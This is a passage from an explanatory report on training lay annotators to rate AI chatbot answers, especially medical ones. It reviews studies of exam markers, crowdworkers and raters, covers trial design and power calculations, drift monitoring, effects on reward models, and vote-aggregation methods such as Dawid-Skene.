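- On two-mark questions, examiners who attended the meeting improved slightly more.
- On essays, new examiners improved more without the meeting.
- On the one four-mark question covered in training, marking became less accurate in both groups, and the meeting made this worse for new examiners.

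With only six people in each group, these differences are uncertain. The study also had no untrained control group, so practice may explain some of the overall improvement. The team leaders both taught the examiners and supplied the reference marks, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the examiners' own teachers.

Beginners may still benefit more from a session than experienced markers do. Raikes and colleagues describe an earlier study in which maths and physics graduates with no teaching or examining experience improved much more after a meeting than experienced examiners did on questions that required complex judgements. But that study had no group trained in another way, so written explanations might have worked just as well. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review, reports several studies in which online or remote training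 was faster and cheaper and didn't harm accuracy.

For a large annotation programme, having a doctor write out reasons costs much less than having one attend every session. Calibrating 100 annotators in groups of eight takes 13 sessions. If a doctor attends each one for two hours, the 26 hours cost $2,860 to $6,500 at Mercor's advertised rates. Writing reasons for 40 responses at six minutes each takes the doctor four hours and costs $440 to $1,000, however many annotators read them.

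It therefore makes sense to have annotators first score separately and read the experts' written explanations, and then to hold meetings about the responses that many still get wrong. If eight annotators have read why "ring a doctor if it doesn't improve" gets a 1 and five of them still give similar answers a 3, the explanation or the rubric probably needs changing, and a meeting is a good way to find out which.

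## Which methods carry over from students and trainee examiners

Much of the research on training is on students, trainee doctors and exam markers. Its results apply to annotators only if the conditions that made a method work also exist in the labelling programme. For example, a method that takes three weeks to work won't help if annotators leave after three days.

### Mistakes that end up in the data

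A student's wrong answer to a practice question does no harm and may help the student learn, but an annotator who learns on real work leaves mistakes in the dataset. If an annotator's accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 80% over the first 200 responses, a teacher would be pleased with the final 80%, but about 60 of the 200 labels would be wrong.

A labelling programme can discard early labels or pay someone else to redo them. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) tested how well AI models give feedback on stories. Its annotators first completed a tutorial and passed a quiz on three stories that experts had labelled. The researchers still checked each annotator's speed and agreement with others after every batch. They removed the work of anyone who failed these checks, and other annotators redid about 360 responses.

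Collecting several labels per item doesn't remove every mistake. Good, Nanis and Su (2014), in *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, had Mechanical Turk workers highlight diseases in medical abstracts, then combined the highlights of 15 workers by vote. A program trained on the combined labels found diseases in new abstracts with an F1 of 0.739, compared with 0.785 when it was trained on experts' labels. The workers had simpler instructions than the experts, which may explain part of the difference.

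### How long annotators stay, and what they want from the job

Students usually stay on a course for months, while crowdworkers can leave whenever they like. Of the 145 people who passed Good and colleagues' test and started work, 65 completed ten abstracts or fewer, and only 23 completed more than 100. How long people stay determines whether training them is worth the money:

cost per extra correct label = training cost / (gain in accuracy × labels per annotator)

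Two hours of training at $20 an hour cost $40. If this raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, an annotator who then labels 50 responses will get five more right, at $8 per extra correct label, while one who labels 2,000 will get 200 more right, at 20 cents each.

Doing the work for longer doesn't by itself make people more accurate. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers made over three to nine months. Some workers described parts of pictures, some wrote questions and answers about them, and some checked other workers' questions and answers. The table shows the average accuracy of workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

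| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The checkers became about 25% faster, but no group became much more or less accurate.

Students also have a reason to learn the subject, while annotators earn money per item or per hour and may do only as much as the job requires. Hata and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,134 workers who judged whether short phrases matched pictures. Some workers had to get 96% of recent gold items right to have their work accepted, and others only 70%. Within each group, only some could see their current score.

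Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four conditions. Workers didn't relax under a low standard or improve significantly under a high one. Of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their score, 200 stopped once it fell below that level. The strict pass mark therefore selected workers rather than teaching them.

But these workers had little to learn, because the task took no special knowledge and most people did it well from the start. Nobody explained their mistakes to them, either. The long-term figures count an answer as right if most other workers agreed with it. That works for pictures, where the majority matched the researchers' verdict on 98.2% of a sample, but most lay annotators could easily be wrong about warfarin and ibuprofen.

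Good and colleagues' workers did get informative feedback, because they could see which diseases they had missed or wrongly highlighted on gold abstracts. Those who completed 100 or more abstracts averaged an F1 of 0.791, compared with 0.764 for all workers. They may have learned from practice, or the better workers may have stayed longer.

### Answers that rest on opinion, and responses that change

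A maths teacher usually knows the right answer, but experts can disagree about a reference label. Kumar and colleagues therefore argue against treating expert ratings as the truth. Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters recommend that the experts themselves start with a practice batch full of unusual cases, to reveal where they read the guidelines differently. Classroom methods that make learners repeat a question until they match the answer key suit only items on which experts firmly agree, and the same is true of Liu and colleagues' Gated Instruction.

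Exam marking resembles annotation more closely here, because researchers usually judge examiners' accuracy against a senior examiner's opinion.

A school syllabus can stay the same for years, but an annotation programme may start rating a new model within months, and the new model will make different mistakes. Some of what annotators learn will still be useful, such as the fact that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. But skill at spotting one model's patterns, which Milička and colleagues' participants may have acquired with GPT-4o, could become useless.

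A standard can also transfer to new material, at least among people who know the subject. *Thinking about making the right mark* includes a study of experienced examiners who were new to about half the questions they marked. Even before training, they gave the same mark as the principal examiner on 90% of maths answers and 83% of physics answers.

### What "novice" means in studies of raters

Studies of rater training often report success with "novices", but many of these novices already know the subject and are new only to the rating form. The results may therefore not carry over to lay annotators.

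For example, *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* describes a three-hour workshop that raised raters' reliability from 0.04 to 0.64. The six novices who attended were all paediatric faculty who already helped to train junior doctors. The workshop could therefore rely on their knowledge of medicine and teaching while it taught them how the form's designers wanted them to score 23 teaching behaviours.

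*Differences between Novice and Expert Raters Assessing Trunk Control* (López-Ruiz, Estrada-Barranco and colleagues, 2023) compared two physiotherapists who had never worked with children with two specialists in children's physiotherapy. All four had the same two-hour training, then rated videos of 96 children with cerebral palsy. The specialists agreed with each other at an ICC of at least 0.93, and the novices at 0.72 to 0.82. A child's score had to change by 5.7 points out of 58 to clearly exceed measurement error when specialists did the rating, and by 11.6 points when novices did. Experience with children seems to have mattered even among qualified physiotherapists, although two raters per group is too few to rule out individual differences.

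Mand, Stibane and colleagues (2023), in *Successful implementation of a rater training program for medical students*, taught raters the subject before teaching them the scoring standard. The five raters were medical students in at least their seventh semester, learning to score videos of simulated emergencies involving children. Two took a two-day course in children's life support, and the other three took a one-day course in teamwork and leadership. All five then scored videos and discussed their scores with the lead researcher.

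The researchers compared each student with the lead researcher at three stages, which gave 15 comparisons. Agreement was high in five, moderate in five and weak in five. They measured agreement with a correlation, which wouldn't reveal a student who was consistently too generous. A programme for lay people that copied this design would have to start with more basic training, because these students had already studied medicine for at least three years.

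This kind of training may therefore correct an annotator's standard, but there is no reason to expect a three-hour workshop on scoring to teach the medical knowledge an annotator lacks.

One study seems to point the other way, because trained non-specialists gave much the same scores as senior doctors. *Assessing competency in less invasive surfactant administration* (Breindahl, Bay and colleagues, 2025) tested participants on a mannequin as they performed a procedure for premature babies, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the windpipe to deliver a drug that keeps the lungs open. The non-specialists, a physician and a medical student, scored the performances on the spot, while two senior neonatologists (specialists in newborn babies) scored videos. All four raters had first scored four practice performances and compared their results. The median score was 73 out of 75 from the non-specialists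 and 74 from the neonatologists, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

However, this comparison covered only performances by ten experienced specialists, who did almost everything right. A rater who gave everyone full marks would also have been only one point from the neonatologists' median. The researchers then relied on the trained non-specialists to score beginners, without checking whether they agreed with the neonatologists on beginners' mistakes. Annotators in a labelling programme most need to recognise bad answers, which this study didn't test. Its non-specialists also had medical training that lay annotators lack.

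### Examiners' background and their training

School exams provide stronger evidence that people can rate well without a specialist background. Meadows and Billington (2010), in *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, had four groups mark parts of GCSE English papers: 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects. According to the paper's introduction, the exam board AQA normally required, largely by custom, that examiners have a relevant degree or equivalent and at least three terms of teaching experience.

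Overall, the four groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates, but not more consistent than the trainee teachers. Some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners, so an exam board that recruits only by qualifications will turn away some good markers.

The undergraduates from other subjects are the closest match to lay annotators in any of these marking studies. But they marked English written by 16-year-olds, which most undergraduates can follow, while few people can follow an argument about drug interactions. Some questions were also harder for particular groups to mark, and simple features such as the maximum mark didn't predict which ones. A labelling programme should therefore test lay annotators on each type of item to find out which types they can handle.

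Other marking research suggests that formal background can matter less than expected. *Thinking about making the right mark* describes an experiment by Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer where people with and without a teaching qualification rated English learners' writing. Both groups could rate reliably, and intensive training improved agreement. Pointer found in *Who should mark our science exams?* that GCSE science markers seemed about equally good at marking biology, chemistry and physics.

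In each case, the markers could understand the answers, and training or a mark scheme could supply the standard. A fact sheet attached to a medical answer is meant to put lay annotators in the same position. If the sheet covers everything relevant, an annotator's background should matter less, although none of these studies tested that.

### Teaching crowdworkers to solve search puzzles

Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested several classroom methods on crowdworkers. The workers had to answer questions that each took several web searches to solve, and write down each step. The researchers assigned 1,872 Mechanical Turk workers in rotation to five conditions. Each form of training used the same two questions, and all workers were then given the same five test questions.

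| Training | Correct test answers | Workers who finished everything | Average pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | $0 |
| Solve two extra questions | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Solve two questions, then see an expert's solution to each | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Read two expert solutions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions worked best and cost the least to deliver, though an expert had to write the solutions first. About half of the workers who were given expert solutions reached at least one test question, as did about half of the untrained workers, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the 13-point difference between the two groups. Only about a quarter reached a test question in the two groups that had to solve extra questions, which makes their results harder to interpret.

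Beginners often learn more from studying solutions than from solving problems, which education researchers call the worked example effect. More advanced students sometimes learn more from solving problems. But Doroudi and colleagues cite a study of students learning to reason about legal cases, in which examples worked better for both beginners and advanced students. This is relevant because rating AI responses resembles legal reasoning more than algebra.

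The third row of the table gives reason to doubt that gold items teach well. Workers in that row saw the same expert solutions as those in the fourth row, but only after attempting the questions, and they did 10 points worse. They did learn to avoid the common mistake of submitting the answer to an intermediate step as the final answer. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that these workers looked for what they had got wrong and ignored the rest of the solution.

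Pay may also have affected the results. Workers who only read the solutions earned 10 cents for each and had to wait 30 seconds before moving on. Workers who had attempted the question first earned nothing extra for reading the solution and could skip it. A student might read it anyway to prepare for an exam, but an annotator loses money by reading it. Programmes should therefore pay annotators for the time they spend reading explanations. Asking a short question about each explanation might also help, as Doroudi and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test this.

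Workers rated the examples 4.08 out of 5 for helping them understand the task, but only 3.25 for improving their search ability in general. They may have learned more about what the researchers wanted than about how to search.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to do without experts by having workers check solutions that other workers had written. Workers who checked a short solution and then a long one got 59% of test answers right, the same as workers who read expert solutions. A subgroup of 34 people, who happened to check a medium-length solution and then a very long one, got 69% right. The researchers picked out this subgroup afterwards, so the result needs to be tested in a new experiment.

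In the first experiment, workers seemed to learn more from longer solutions, whether or not the final answer was right. That makes sense for web searches, because a worker can learn a useful method from someone who makes a mistake at the end. It would be risky with medical answers, because an annotator who studies a long, well-written explanation of why ibuprofen is fine with warfarin will learn something false.

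### Six methods compared

In the table, "tested" means tried on crowdworkers or examiners. None of these tests involved lay people rating the quality of AI answers, so a programme should still try each method on its own annotators.

| Method | What carries over | What doesn't | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Studying expert-scored responses, with reasons, before starting | The hope that a few examples will teach a whole subject | Tested on web searches and on telling AI text from human text; inferred for rating quality |
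| Practice to mastery | Practising until scores on new items reach a set standard | Treating a pass as proof of expert-level judgement | Tested only in combination with selection |
| Spaced practice | Short refreshers for annotators who stay for weeks | Any plan that depends on people coming back next week | Inferred |
| Delayed feedback | Occasional reports on patterns such as leniency | Waiting to correct a factual error | Inferred |
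| Deliberately hard practice | Borderline items, once annotators can handle clear ones | Making beginners struggle before they see a solution | Attempting first tested on web searches, with poor results; borderline items inferred |
| Peer discussion | Correcting difficult labels when a written rule settles the matter | Learning facts that nobody in the group knows | Tested for correcting answers; weak evidence that it improves later work |

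In practice to mastery, people continue until they reach a set standard. Breindahl and colleagues trained beginners this way, giving them a minute of feedback after each attempt until they scored at least 39 out of 40 twice in a row. The typical beginner took six attempts, but the range was four to nine, so a fixed course of six would have stopped some people too early. After passing, the beginners were still slower than the experts and less skilled with the instrument used to see into the throat. The study is about performing a procedure, so applying it to rating is an inference. But annotators who pass a test on 20 responses may also lack skills that the test doesn't measure.

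More practice doesn't always help. Mand and colleagues' students scored nine more videos over four weeks after their group sessions, and their agreement with the lead researcher didn't improve. It makes sense to end practice when an annotator's results level off, and to find out why if they are still below the standard.

Spaced practice spreads learning over days or weeks, which generally helps students remember. Gated Instruction spaced out its later gold questions but gave no feedback on them, so it didn't test whether spacing helps annotators learn.

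Delayed feedback does a student little harm, but an annotator who waits a week to learn that they were wrong to approve advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin may approve the same dangerous advice many times before then. Exam boards have faced a similar problem. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* describes a traditional system in which senior examiners checked more of each examiner's work during the marking period but didn't give feedback on those later checks.

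Hard practice can help students because the effort makes them remember more. But difficulty also gives annotators a reason to quit, as it may have done for the workers Doroudi and colleagues studied. A practice set of only borderline answers could also make annotators overestimate how common such answers are and hesitate over sound ones.

Research on examiners adds to the evidence that written explanations can replace a discussion meeting. In another experiment in *Thinking about making the right mark*, 29 experienced biology examiners received different pairings of a meeting, personal feedback and the senior examiner's written notes on marked papers. Before training, examiners gave the same mark as the senior examiner 74% of the time. Afterwards the four groups reached 77% to 80%, and no pairing was clearly better than another. *Online or face-to-face?* randomly assigned 89 experienced history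 examiners to online or face-to-face training, and both groups improved by similar amounts. Neither experiment included an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### The case for treating annotators as trainees

Much of this contrast between learners and annotators applies only to annotators who work briefly, and many work for much longer. In Hata and colleagues' data, the busiest fifth of workers did about 90% of the work, and the busiest 1% of those describing pictures worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days each. Even in an open marketplace, most labels can come from people who stay long enough to learn. OpenAI's summary labellers had paid training, office hours and a chat room, which is more support than some trainees get.

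If long-term, well-paid annotators resemble trainees, research on new examiners should apply to them, and some of it is encouraging. Raikes and colleagues describe improvement among maths and physics graduates, and *Thinking about making the right mark* gives figures for them. Each subject had six graduates and six experienced examiners, all of whom attended one meeting of five to six hours.

| Same mark as the principal examiner | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
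|---|---|---|
| Physics graduates | 76% | 84% |
| Experienced physics examiners | 83% | 85% |
| Maths graduates | 84% | 88% |
| Experienced maths examiners | 90% | 89% |

People who had never taught or marked came within a point of the experienced examiners in a single day. The physics graduates gained most on questions that needed more complex judgement, where their agreement rose from 67% to 77%. Every group had a meeting, so practice may account for part of the gain.

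Every graduate in the study had a degree relevant to the subject they marked. The study is therefore good evidence for treating a long-term annotator with a pharmacy degree like a trainee examiner when the answers are about medicines, but much weaker evidence for doing the same with an annotator who has a history degree, however long they stay.

Long service and good pay make training worth its cost, and they give annotators time to practise and a reason to read explanations. But mistakes on live work still enter the data, experts still disagree, and new models still have new faults. Training also may not remove every personal habit. Greatorex and colleagues cite a study by Lunz and O'Neill in which retraining didn't change how lenient or severe examiners were.

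A programme can give everyone a few worked examples and a short test, then offer longer training to people who are still there after a week or two. Early results can help it choose whom to train further. In Hata and colleagues' data, workers' average accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when everyone was assumed to perform at the overall average. Those predictions covered only workers who completed at least 200 tasks without being taught, so they can't show who would benefit most from training.

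## Testing whether the training worked and whether it lasts

Testing whether training made annotators rate more like the experts requires an untrained comparison group. A second test some weeks later is needed to check whether any gain lasts.

### A fair test

1. Experts label a large pool of responses that no annotator has seen. They don't see any lay scores, because an expert who knows that most annotators approved an answer may hesitate to fail it.
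2. The programme assigns annotators at random to training or no training. If people could choose, the keener ones would probably pick the training. Both groups get the same rubric and fact sheets.
3. In the same week, each annotator rates 20 responses, which the programme picks at random from the pool and mixes into ordinary work.
4. The programme compares the two groups' agreement with the expert labels. It counts everyone it assigned, including people who did badly in training, and reports how many left each group.
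5. About a month later, both groups rate new responses, some from the same model and some from a newer one. Only then does the untrained group get the training.

### How many annotators the test needs

Suppose untrained annotators match the expert label on 60% of responses, and the programme hopes training will raise this to 70%. It wants 80% power, meaning that if the training really has this effect, the test will detect it four times out of five. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the formula is:

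judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)²

About 353 judgments per group would be enough if 353 people each judged one response. But 20 judgments by one person aren't independent, because someone who is too lenient about one response will probably be too lenient about others. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the programme has to multiply the total by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. It then needs about 1,024 judgments per group, or 52 people making 20 judgments each.

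| Judgments per person | Judgments per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 10 | 671 | 68 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 52 |
| 50 | 2,083 | 42 |
| 100 | 3,848 | 39 |

Once each person has made about 20 judgments, collecting more from them adds little. Even with unlimited judgments per person, the test would need 36 people per group. If a fifth of annotators are likely to leave before the follow-up, the programme should start with 65 per group instead of 52. Detecting a smaller rise, from 60% to 65%, takes about 213 people per group.

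Many programmes have fewer annotators than that. With 10 people per group and 20 judgments each, the smallest rise the test would reliably detect is a little over 20 points, so you could conclude very little about the training from a result of "no significant difference".

The formula also doesn't account for which responses are rated. If everyone rates the same 20 responses, the result may hold only for those 20, so step 3 uses a large pool. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a framework for the similar choice of whether to spend a budget on more items or on more raters per item.

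### Gains that training didn't cause

Sturman, Ostini and colleagues (2017), in *"On the same page"?*, gave 16 family doctors who examine medical students a written comparison of their own marks with their colleagues'. The researchers found no significant effect after allowing for how difficult each case was. Before that adjustment, the examiners seemed to be converging, as the researchers had hoped. On one of the two types of case, the stricter examiners' average mark rose by 0.37 on a 7-point scale after the feedback, and the more lenient examiners' average fell by 0.18.

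The study had no comparison group, and some convergence would probably have happened anyway, because people with extreme results tend to be closer to average the next time (regression to the mean). On the same type of case, examiners' average marks in 2012 correlated only 0.42 with their marks in early 2013, before anyone got feedback. An examiner who marked one point below average in 2012 would therefore, on average, mark only about 0.4 points below average in 2013. Like the examiners who valued their standardisation meetings, these doctors still found the feedback useful, rating it 4.3 out of 5.

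| What raises the score | How it happens | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | The programme trains people with low scores, some of whom were unlucky | Assign the low scorers at random to training or none |
| An easier second round | The later responses have more obvious faults | Give both groups responses from the same pool |
| Removal of weak raters | The final average leaves them out, as Badawi and colleagues' did with one reviewer | Count everyone assigned |
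| Practice on the test items | Annotators remember the answers or hear them from colleagues | Use responses nobody has seen |
| Extra care on gold items | Annotators recognise a test and slow down | Have experts check a random sample of ordinary work |

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses the last problem mathematically. In its model, a company checks n of an annotator's labels and pays a bonus if they pass, and the annotator decides how much effort the bonus is worth. If effort were fixed, the risk of misjudging an annotator would fall exponentially as the company checked more labels. Because annotators adjust their effort to the check, the improvement is much slower, in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Checking 400 labels instead of 100 reduces that quantity by only a little more than half.

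Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that gold items should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary work. In their experiments with paid annotators, such items revealed behaviour better than attention checks did. But items with near-certain answers mainly test effort. An annotator can improve on them by reading more carefully and still misjudge borderline answers. Experts should therefore also relabel some ordinary work from both groups, without knowing which group it came from.

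### How raters' standards drift

Training can work and then wear off. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners in a practical medical exam scored the same filmed performances 6.2% lower late in the sequence than early in it, so the examiners must have changed. The effect was small, and earlier studies of such exams had found drift in both directions.

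Drift also happens over years. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the markers of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' severity and consistency weren't stable, so one year's results didn't reliably predict the next year's. The group became more stable when most markers stayed on, and less stable when many newcomers joined at once. If annotators behave similarly, a programme with high turnover should recheck everyone after each large intake.

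A programme therefore can't measure an annotator's leniency once and subtract it from their scores forever. Exam researchers use a statistical model called the many-facet Rasch model to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work. For a yes-or-no rating, its simplest form is:

log(chance of a pass / chance of a fail) = quality of the response − severity of the rater

*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* extends this by estimating severity separately for each period. Unlike with a simple average, a batch of bad answers doesn't make an annotator look strict. The model needs some responses rated by several annotators to separate an annotator's strictness from the quality of the batch. Myford and Wolfe (2009) also present several indices for detecting drift in raters' standards, using marks from an American school exam in English literature.

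### Control charts and hidden repeats

A control chart is simpler. Each week, the programme plots an annotator's agreement with the reference labels and looks for results outside these limits:

long-run average p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a labeller who averages 80% on 50 gold items a week, the chart's lower limit is 63%. The chart will catch a sudden collapse but usually miss a slide to 75%. A second rule, investigating after eight weeks in a row below the average, helps detect slow drift. If the labeller's accuracy hasn't changed, the chance that any given eight weeks will all fall below the average is only about 1 in 256.

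Drift across the whole group is easier to detect. If 40 annotators rate 2,000 gold items between them, the lower limit rises to about 77%. This assumes they rate different items. If everyone rates the same 50 items, a few unusually hard ones can pull the whole group below the limit.

Hidden repeats help explain a fall in agreement. The programme gives annotators some responses they rated weeks earlier, without telling them, much as OpenAI's summary team repeated one kind of comparison. If agreement has fallen on new responses but the old ones still get the same scores, the new responses are probably harder, and annotators need examples of the new faults. If annotators gave a 1 in March to an answer that tells the parents of a feverish baby to "ring a doctor if it doesn't improve", and give it a 3 in June, their standard has changed, and they should go back to the original examples. Experts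 should re-rate a few old responses too, because their standard can change.

Retraining makes sense when a chart gives a signal, the rubric changes, many new people join or a new model arrives. A refresher given to people after a bad week will nearly always seem to work, because of regression to the mean. If enough people need one, the programme can give it to a random half of them first and compare the two halves.

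Frequent checks limit how much work a failing annotator can spoil before being caught. In *Help Me Write a Story*, all 64 annotators had passed a quiz, but after the batch checks other annotators still had to redo about 360 responses, or about 6% of the total. The researchers graded a person's work by hand if their agreement with others, median time per story or variation in time looked unusual.

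Comparing annotators with one another does not reveal drift that they all share. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, two of 29 professional annotators rated each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. A pair could still meet that threshold if both gradually became more lenient.

### Responses from a newer model

Annotators may learn patterns specific to one model instead of the experts' standard. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the relation between lay and physician ratings depended on the chatbot. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, they tended to trust answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. The study was small, so these patterns are uncertain. If they are real, annotators who learned from ChatGPT's answers to distrust easy-to-read ones could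 misjudge Gemini's by applying the same rule.

Lay readers also seem to rely on qualities that a new model can improve without improving anything else. The lay judges in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* often said they preferred a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow, while the experts talked more about the narrator's perspective. An annotator who can recognize a bad medical answer only by its clumsy writing will no longer be able to do so when the next model writes smoothly.

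The follow-up test should therefore give each person about 20 responses from the old model and 20 from the new one, with fresh expert labels for the new responses. If the trained group is still ahead on the old model but not on the new one, its members probably learned the old model's habits. If their lead has shrunk on both, they have probably forgotten some of the training. Telling these two results apart takes more data than measuring either lead, so a small programme may get only a rough answer.

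### Whether the trained model improves

Closer agreement with experts is the goal in itself when developers use labels to test a model, but when they use labels to train one, the benefit depends on which errors the annotators have stopped making. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who judges some comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. Suppose annotators choose the safer of two answers 80% of the time when they judge carefully, and a quarter of all labels are random. The safer answer then gets 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50%, or 72.5%, of the votes. The reward model will still learn to prefer it, though by a smaller margin.

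Suppose every annotator is careful, but most don't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, and 70% choose the answer that recommends it. The reward model will learn to score the dangerous answer higher. Training that makes annotators more careful may therefore raise agreement a lot without changing which answers the model scores higher. Correcting one shared mistake may matter more, even if it barely changes average agreement. More generally, training a model on lay approval can reward answers that only look right.

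*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the closest experiment. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons, with more help on some sets than others, and the researchers trained a reward model on each.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average test score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before these labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Guidelines and notes on what the task called for as well | 72.1 |
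| The full procedure, with search engines and advanced language models | 74.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before this labelling had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first two gains could be partly due to the choice of comparisons. The last gain is too large for that choice to explain. It suggests that giving annotators a way to look up facts can improve the trained model, although some of the benefit may have come from annotators adopting the language models' opinions. The experiment didn't compare lay people with experts or test annotator training.

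Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing lay and expert labels in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They trained a reward model on 155,577 votes by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and tested it on comparisons in maths, science and coding that qualified people or automatic checkers had labelled. Its average loss, a measure of error, was 0.663, compared with 0.693 for giving every answer a 50% chance. The model had therefore learned very little from the votes about these comparisons.

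The researchers then used 6,796 of the qualified labels to work out which votes helped most, and gave those votes more weight. The reward model's loss fell to 0.557, and the typical probability it gave to the right answer rose from about 52% to 57%. So the crowd's votes contained useful information that equal weighting had hidden. But Arena's users also ask about many other subjects, so we can't tell how much of the original failure came from their lack of expertise.

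The results of a Google method are similarly hard to interpret. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes how a language model first labels a large pool of examples, and experts then label only those near the boundary between categories. This reportedly matched or improved performance with up to 10,000 times less training data. The method changes both who labels and which examples they label, so the saving can't be credited to expertise alone.

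Better lay labels may also fail to improve a reward model that is already good. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, and that when they do, only the highest-quality labels improve them further. If a reward model already matches experts 80% of the time, labels from people whose agreement with experts has risen from 60% to 70% may do little to improve it.

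No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same reward model on lay and expert labels for the same responses. A programme could run a small version by having untrained annotators, trained annotators and experts label the same few thousand comparisons. It would then train a reward model on each set of labels, repeating each run several times to allow for chance variation, and test all the models on new expert labels.

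Even that wouldn't show which labels produce the best chatbot. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the most accurate judge on a fixed test didn't necessarily produce the best model. With one specially trained judge, the model's quality rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. At the same point in training, a model trained with an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542. The final step is therefore to train a language model with each reward model and have experts compare the answers without knowing which labels were used to train each model.

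## Dealing with the gap that remains

Even well-trained lay annotators will probably miss some faults that experts would catch. A programme can combine several lay ratings, correct its overall figures for known error rates, send some responses to experts, or use a model judge instead. The right choice depends largely on whether annotators make different mistakes or the same ones.

### Majority votes

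Suppose each annotator flags 60% of unsafe responses, and their misses are unrelated. The chance that at least two of three annotators flag an unsafe response is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65%

If each annotator flags 60% of unsafe responses, a majority vote of five annotators catches 68%, so paying for five times as many labels catches only eight more of every hundred unsafe responses. If each annotator flags only 40%, voting lowers the share caught to 35% with three annotators and 32% with five.

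An average sensitivity of 60% can hide both situations. In the earlier example, annotators caught 27 of 30 responses that ignored an emergency, but only 9 of 30 with a dangerous drug interaction. A majority vote of three annotators would catch about 97% of the first kind and 22% of the second. Overall sensitivity would stay at about 59%, and nearly all the remaining misses would involve drug interactions.

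The programme can also change how many flags it requires. The table assumes that each annotator has 60% sensitivity and 85.7% specificity, and again that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 60% | 14% |
| At least two of three flag it | 65% | 6% |
| At least one of three flags it | 94% | 37% |

The last rule works well as a first screen if experts can review everything it flags.

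Pooling labels is most useful when ordinary readers already have the skill the task needs. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to rate the emotions in 100 news headlines. On average, the combined ratings of four workers agreed with the experts as well as one expert did. Matching an expert took two workers for anger and nine for surprise, and even ten weren't enough for fear. On another task, workers voted nine to one against an expert label that turned out to be wrong. These tasks required only a good grasp of English, so there is no reason to expect four lay annotators to match one doctor on drug interactions.

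### Weighting votes by each annotator's record

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. They were working on patient records, but the method also suits safe-or-unsafe labels:

1. Take the majority vote on each response as a provisional answer.
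2. Use these answers to estimate each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of responses that are unsafe.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the chance that each response is unsafe. Votes from annotators who seem reliable now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. A response with a 75% chance of being unsafe counts as three-quarters unsafe and one-quarter safe.

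Step 3 compares two numbers:

U = share of unsafe responses × chance of each annotator's verdict if the response is unsafe, all multiplied together

S = share of safe responses × chance of each annotator's verdict if the response is safe, all multiplied together

The chance that a response is unsafe, given its labels, is U / (U + S), where U is the probability that a response is unsafe and gets those labels, and S is the probability that it is safe and gets them. Suppose 30% of responses are unsafe. Annotator A has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, while B and C each have 50% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If only A flags a response, U is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0675, and S is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.0224. The response has a 75% chance of being unsafe, although a majority vote would pass it.

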